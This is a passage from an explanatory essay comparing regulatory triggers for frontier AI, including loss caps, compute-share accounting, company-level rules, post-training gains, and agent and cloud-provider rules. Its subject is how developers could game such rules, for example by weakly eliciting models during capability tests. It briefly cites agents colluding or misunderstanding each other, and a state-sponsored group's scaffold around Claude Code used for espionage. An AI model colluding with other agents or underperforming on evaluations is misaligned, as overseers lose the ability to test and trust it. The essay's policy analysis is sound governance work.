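Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to recover anything the company had hidden. Honest changes to training are harder to judge. A developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps instead of continuing the text, and either change could raise the measured loss.

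In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise perplexity while doing only trivial harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. A loss limit looks enforceable on a handful of companies if the test set is secret and auditors can inspect the training run. Pachocki's post names no outside judge, and without one a voluntary limit would depend on the companies' good faith.

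### How much a loss cap would slow progress

OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to o3 shows roughly what might happen under a cap on loss. Loss barely fell between the two models, yet o3, which came about two years later, scored about 21 points higher on Epoch's index. OpenAI was free to make its base models more efficient during that time, as it would be under a limit that applied only to loss.

Ivanov similarly estimates that open-weight models improved about half as fast when loss was held fixed. If this result carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though the 95% interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially if post-training and inference were the only ways left to improve.

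The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Companies under a cap would move staff and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could make progress faster than the historical figure. But reinforcement learning seems to work better on stronger base models, so its returns might shrink if base models stopped improving.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that does AI research better than people do. That system could then most likely build even more capable ones despite a loss cap. If they are right, the cap would fail in the area where Pachocki most wants to avoid a surprise.

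Research would also continue during the cap. Lorica relays Anthropic's point that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. Suppose a cap lasts a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold, as Ho and colleagues very roughly estimate. On the day the cap ends, a company could train a model that would have taken six times the compute a year earlier. If someone stole or leaked the methods, a rival outside the agreement could use them immediately.

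Stein-Perlman sees this as a reason to limit AI research itself instead of individual models. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, and that slowing AI does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the time gained. They support the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but would like it much more if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms. That seems right, because a loss cap alone would slow one source of progress while companies could keep drawing on the others.

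### Limiting the compute that goes to research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the research directly. A company would cap the share of its computing power that goes to making AI more capable, and use the rest for serving customers, safety work or other purposes. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%.

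Under the accounting method, the company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also include their code and datasets, which agent started them and what further jobs they launched. Entries for jobs that run a finished model include the number of tokens and, where possible, the transcript.

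Next the company converts time on different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and staff then decide which jobs count as capabilities work. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and any internal use of models that helps with these, even if the work also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

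The result might look like this before any cap:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps train models | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first and third rows add up to the 66%. The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

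The random sample is a clever check, but it can miss mislabelled work. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work is used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some of it. If the figure is 1%, the chance is only 26%. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from a description written by the company.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about companies that run research on outside computers that the log doesn't cover, or that label capabilities research as something else. Staff could do either without explicitly lying, and sometimes without the leadership knowing. Some customers also have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their text. An auditor sees only token counts for those jobs, which would make it harder to tell whether a supposed customer was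 really doing research for the company.

Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rule. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research could be using 26%, nearly a third more.

A cap on the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research doesn't limit the absolute amount. Suppose a company cuts that share from 66% to 20% while its total compute grows fourfold a year. After about ten months, it would be using as much compute for capabilities research as before the cut.

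The broad definition of capabilities work could also discourage elicitation. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers fine-tune it and build better scaffolds, and the same techniques could improve the company's products. If auditors counted this work towards the cap, a company would have a reason to do less of it.

Unlike a loss limit, this rule would apply to post-training, because reinforcement learning runs and the experiments behind them count as capabilities research. It would make a jump less likely but wouldn't detect one. A discovery that took little compute, or a scaffold built by a customer, would barely count toward the cap. The rule would also leave a compute overhang, as Larsen and colleagues note, since a company could move its chips back to research as soon as the cap ended.

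### Rules that attach to companies

In *Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. The rules would cover companies based on their size or research spending, and the duties would apply to the whole organisation. Goemans and colleagues say such duties might include reporting channels for staff, safety committees, clear responsibility for decisions and, in stricter versions, registration or a licence.

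Accountants already measure revenue and spending, and a company usually knows long before a training run whether it will exceed a given figure. Changes in training method don't affect this. Under a rule based on revenue or spending, Anthropic would be covered even if all its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. The company would also have to consider a new scaffold or a longer reasoning mode even if it released no new model. For example, Goemans and colleagues suggest that the company's internal rules could require an extra review before it offers a model with extended reasoning.

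A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing could afford a frontier model but would not meet SB 53's revenue test. A research-spending test would cover it. But research spending is easier to relabel than revenue, for instance as product development, and a company could also move research to a partner or a subsidiary. SB 53 limits the second method of avoidance by counting affiliates' revenue.

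Small companies are the main gap in rules that apply only above a spending threshold. Epoch estimated that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that is roughly $400,000 of computing, though the true cost would be higher because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. A small firm could do that much training on an open base model and stay far below any spending threshold aimed at large developers.

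Goemans and colleagues generally favour company-level rules but agree that such rules work poorly for open-weight models and for development spread across many organisations. They add that licences could protect established companies from competition, and that companies might comply formally while changing little. The expert report that shaped SB 53 preferred compute thresholds to developer-based ones for now, and LawAI agreed.

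Lawmakers can also combine rules for companies with rules for models, as in Anthropic's proposal for a 10^25 threshold that applies only to large developers. They could use a company-level rule to decide who must test, then use the test results to decide which models need safeguards.

### Gains that happen after training

Even a company that follows all these rules can't foresee everything customers will do with its model. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training "non-model gains", and divide them into three kinds.

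Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Asset gain comes from resources the developer doesn't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

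This classification covers what happens to a model after standard post-training, which none of the training-based triggers can measure. It therefore excludes the large reinforcement learning runs behind o1 and o3, which are part of standard post-training.

Non-model gains make it hard to find the most a model can do, so Goemans and colleagues support testing what an actor with given resources could get it to do in a given time. A law that used such a test as a trigger might require safeguards if someone with $10,000 and a month could get the bug-finding model to build exploits in half of its attempts.

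This is a better standard than an unlimited search because it sets a budget, so testers know when they can stop. But the answer would change over time. Suppose the necessary attempts cost $100,000 today. If the price of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Epoch estimates, they would cost $10,000 in 12 to 17 months. The model would then meet the trigger without any change to its weights. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer might still not anticipate everything others could elicit. They want developers to watch public benchmarks and code-sharing sites for new techniques and retest their models.

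### Rules for systems, agents and cloud providers

Some duties could fall on whoever adds the capability. If a coding assistant is much more capable than the model inside it, the firm that built the assistant is in the best position to test it. Goemans and colleagues would exempt most firms that build products on existing models, because a language-learning app or a customer service agent doesn't advance the frontier. It would be hard to find the few systems that do among a very large number, and regulators wouldn't know about an attacker's private scaffold.

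Rules for agents would limit what agents can access and do, require identifiers that link each agent to someone responsible, and set standards for how agents communicate. These rules address failures that evaluators can't find by testing a single model, such as agents colluding or misunderstanding each other.

Cloud providers could watch for misuse because large-scale inference needs their chips. They could verify customers' identities, scan a limited set of activity for dangerous content, or look for unusual patterns of computing use. Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. For example, a provider might inspect detailed logs only when a classifier flags dangerous content while computing use rises sharply, and the customer has no known legitimate reason for either.

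The computing pattern alone would often reveal nothing. In the earlier example, a model used 10^19 FLOP to write 50 million tokens, which is about nine hours of work for one Nvidia A100 at full capacity. No cloud provider would find this unusual. Scanning content raises serious privacy problems, and providers can't easily inspect what customers run on rented hardware. Someone with an open model and their own chips would avoid the cloud.

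Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection that regulators should concentrate on models because the base model still limits what scaffolds and longer runs can achieve. They concede that many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that gains from outside the model increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. They want rules for systems and companies as well as models.

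This objection became stronger after the paper appeared in June 2026, because OpenAI's figures then showed that its base models were improving quickly again. Model-level rules may therefore remain more important than the paper suggests. But better base models also make complex scaffolds work better, as Goemans and colleagues point out, so both kinds of gain can grow at once.

The other objection is that these alternatives are premature or unworkable, and would spread limited resources across many weak rules. Goemans and colleagues admit that some may prove impossible, but argue that governments should prepare them before model-level rules clearly fail. Their argument is persuasive for research into the options and for company-level rules, which regulators could build on existing accounts, but much less so for cloud monitoring, whose legal and commercial feasibility nobody has investigated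 in depth. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so their caution about the cloud is informed, but they also have an interest in the matter.

### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | What it measures | Who measures it | When it acts | Does it catch a post-training jump? | How a company or user could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
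| Training compute | Operations used in training | Developer; cloud providers can check only part | Before and during training | Only if the extra training crosses the threshold | Distil a larger model; leave some compute out of the count |
| Capability tests | Success at dangerous tasks | Developer, outside evaluator or government | After training, or at checkpoints | Yes, if someone repeats the test | Elicit weakly; report only the lowest score |
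| Pretraining loss | Prediction of unseen text | Developer, ideally with an auditor | During pretraining | No | Raise the loss on purpose; change the tokenizer |
| Share of compute for research | GPU-hours by purpose | Developer, with an outside auditor | Continuously, before a model exists | It slows the research but doesn't detect a jump | Use outside computers; mislabel research |
| Company size or research spending | Revenue or spending | Company accountants and auditors | Before training | It covers large companies' models but doesn't detect a jump | Relabel spending; move research to a partner |
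| Rules for systems, agents and cloud providers | What people can do with the model, and how they use it | Developers, system builders and cloud providers | Mostly after release | It can catch new scaffolds and longer runs | Keep the scaffold private; run an open model on private chips |
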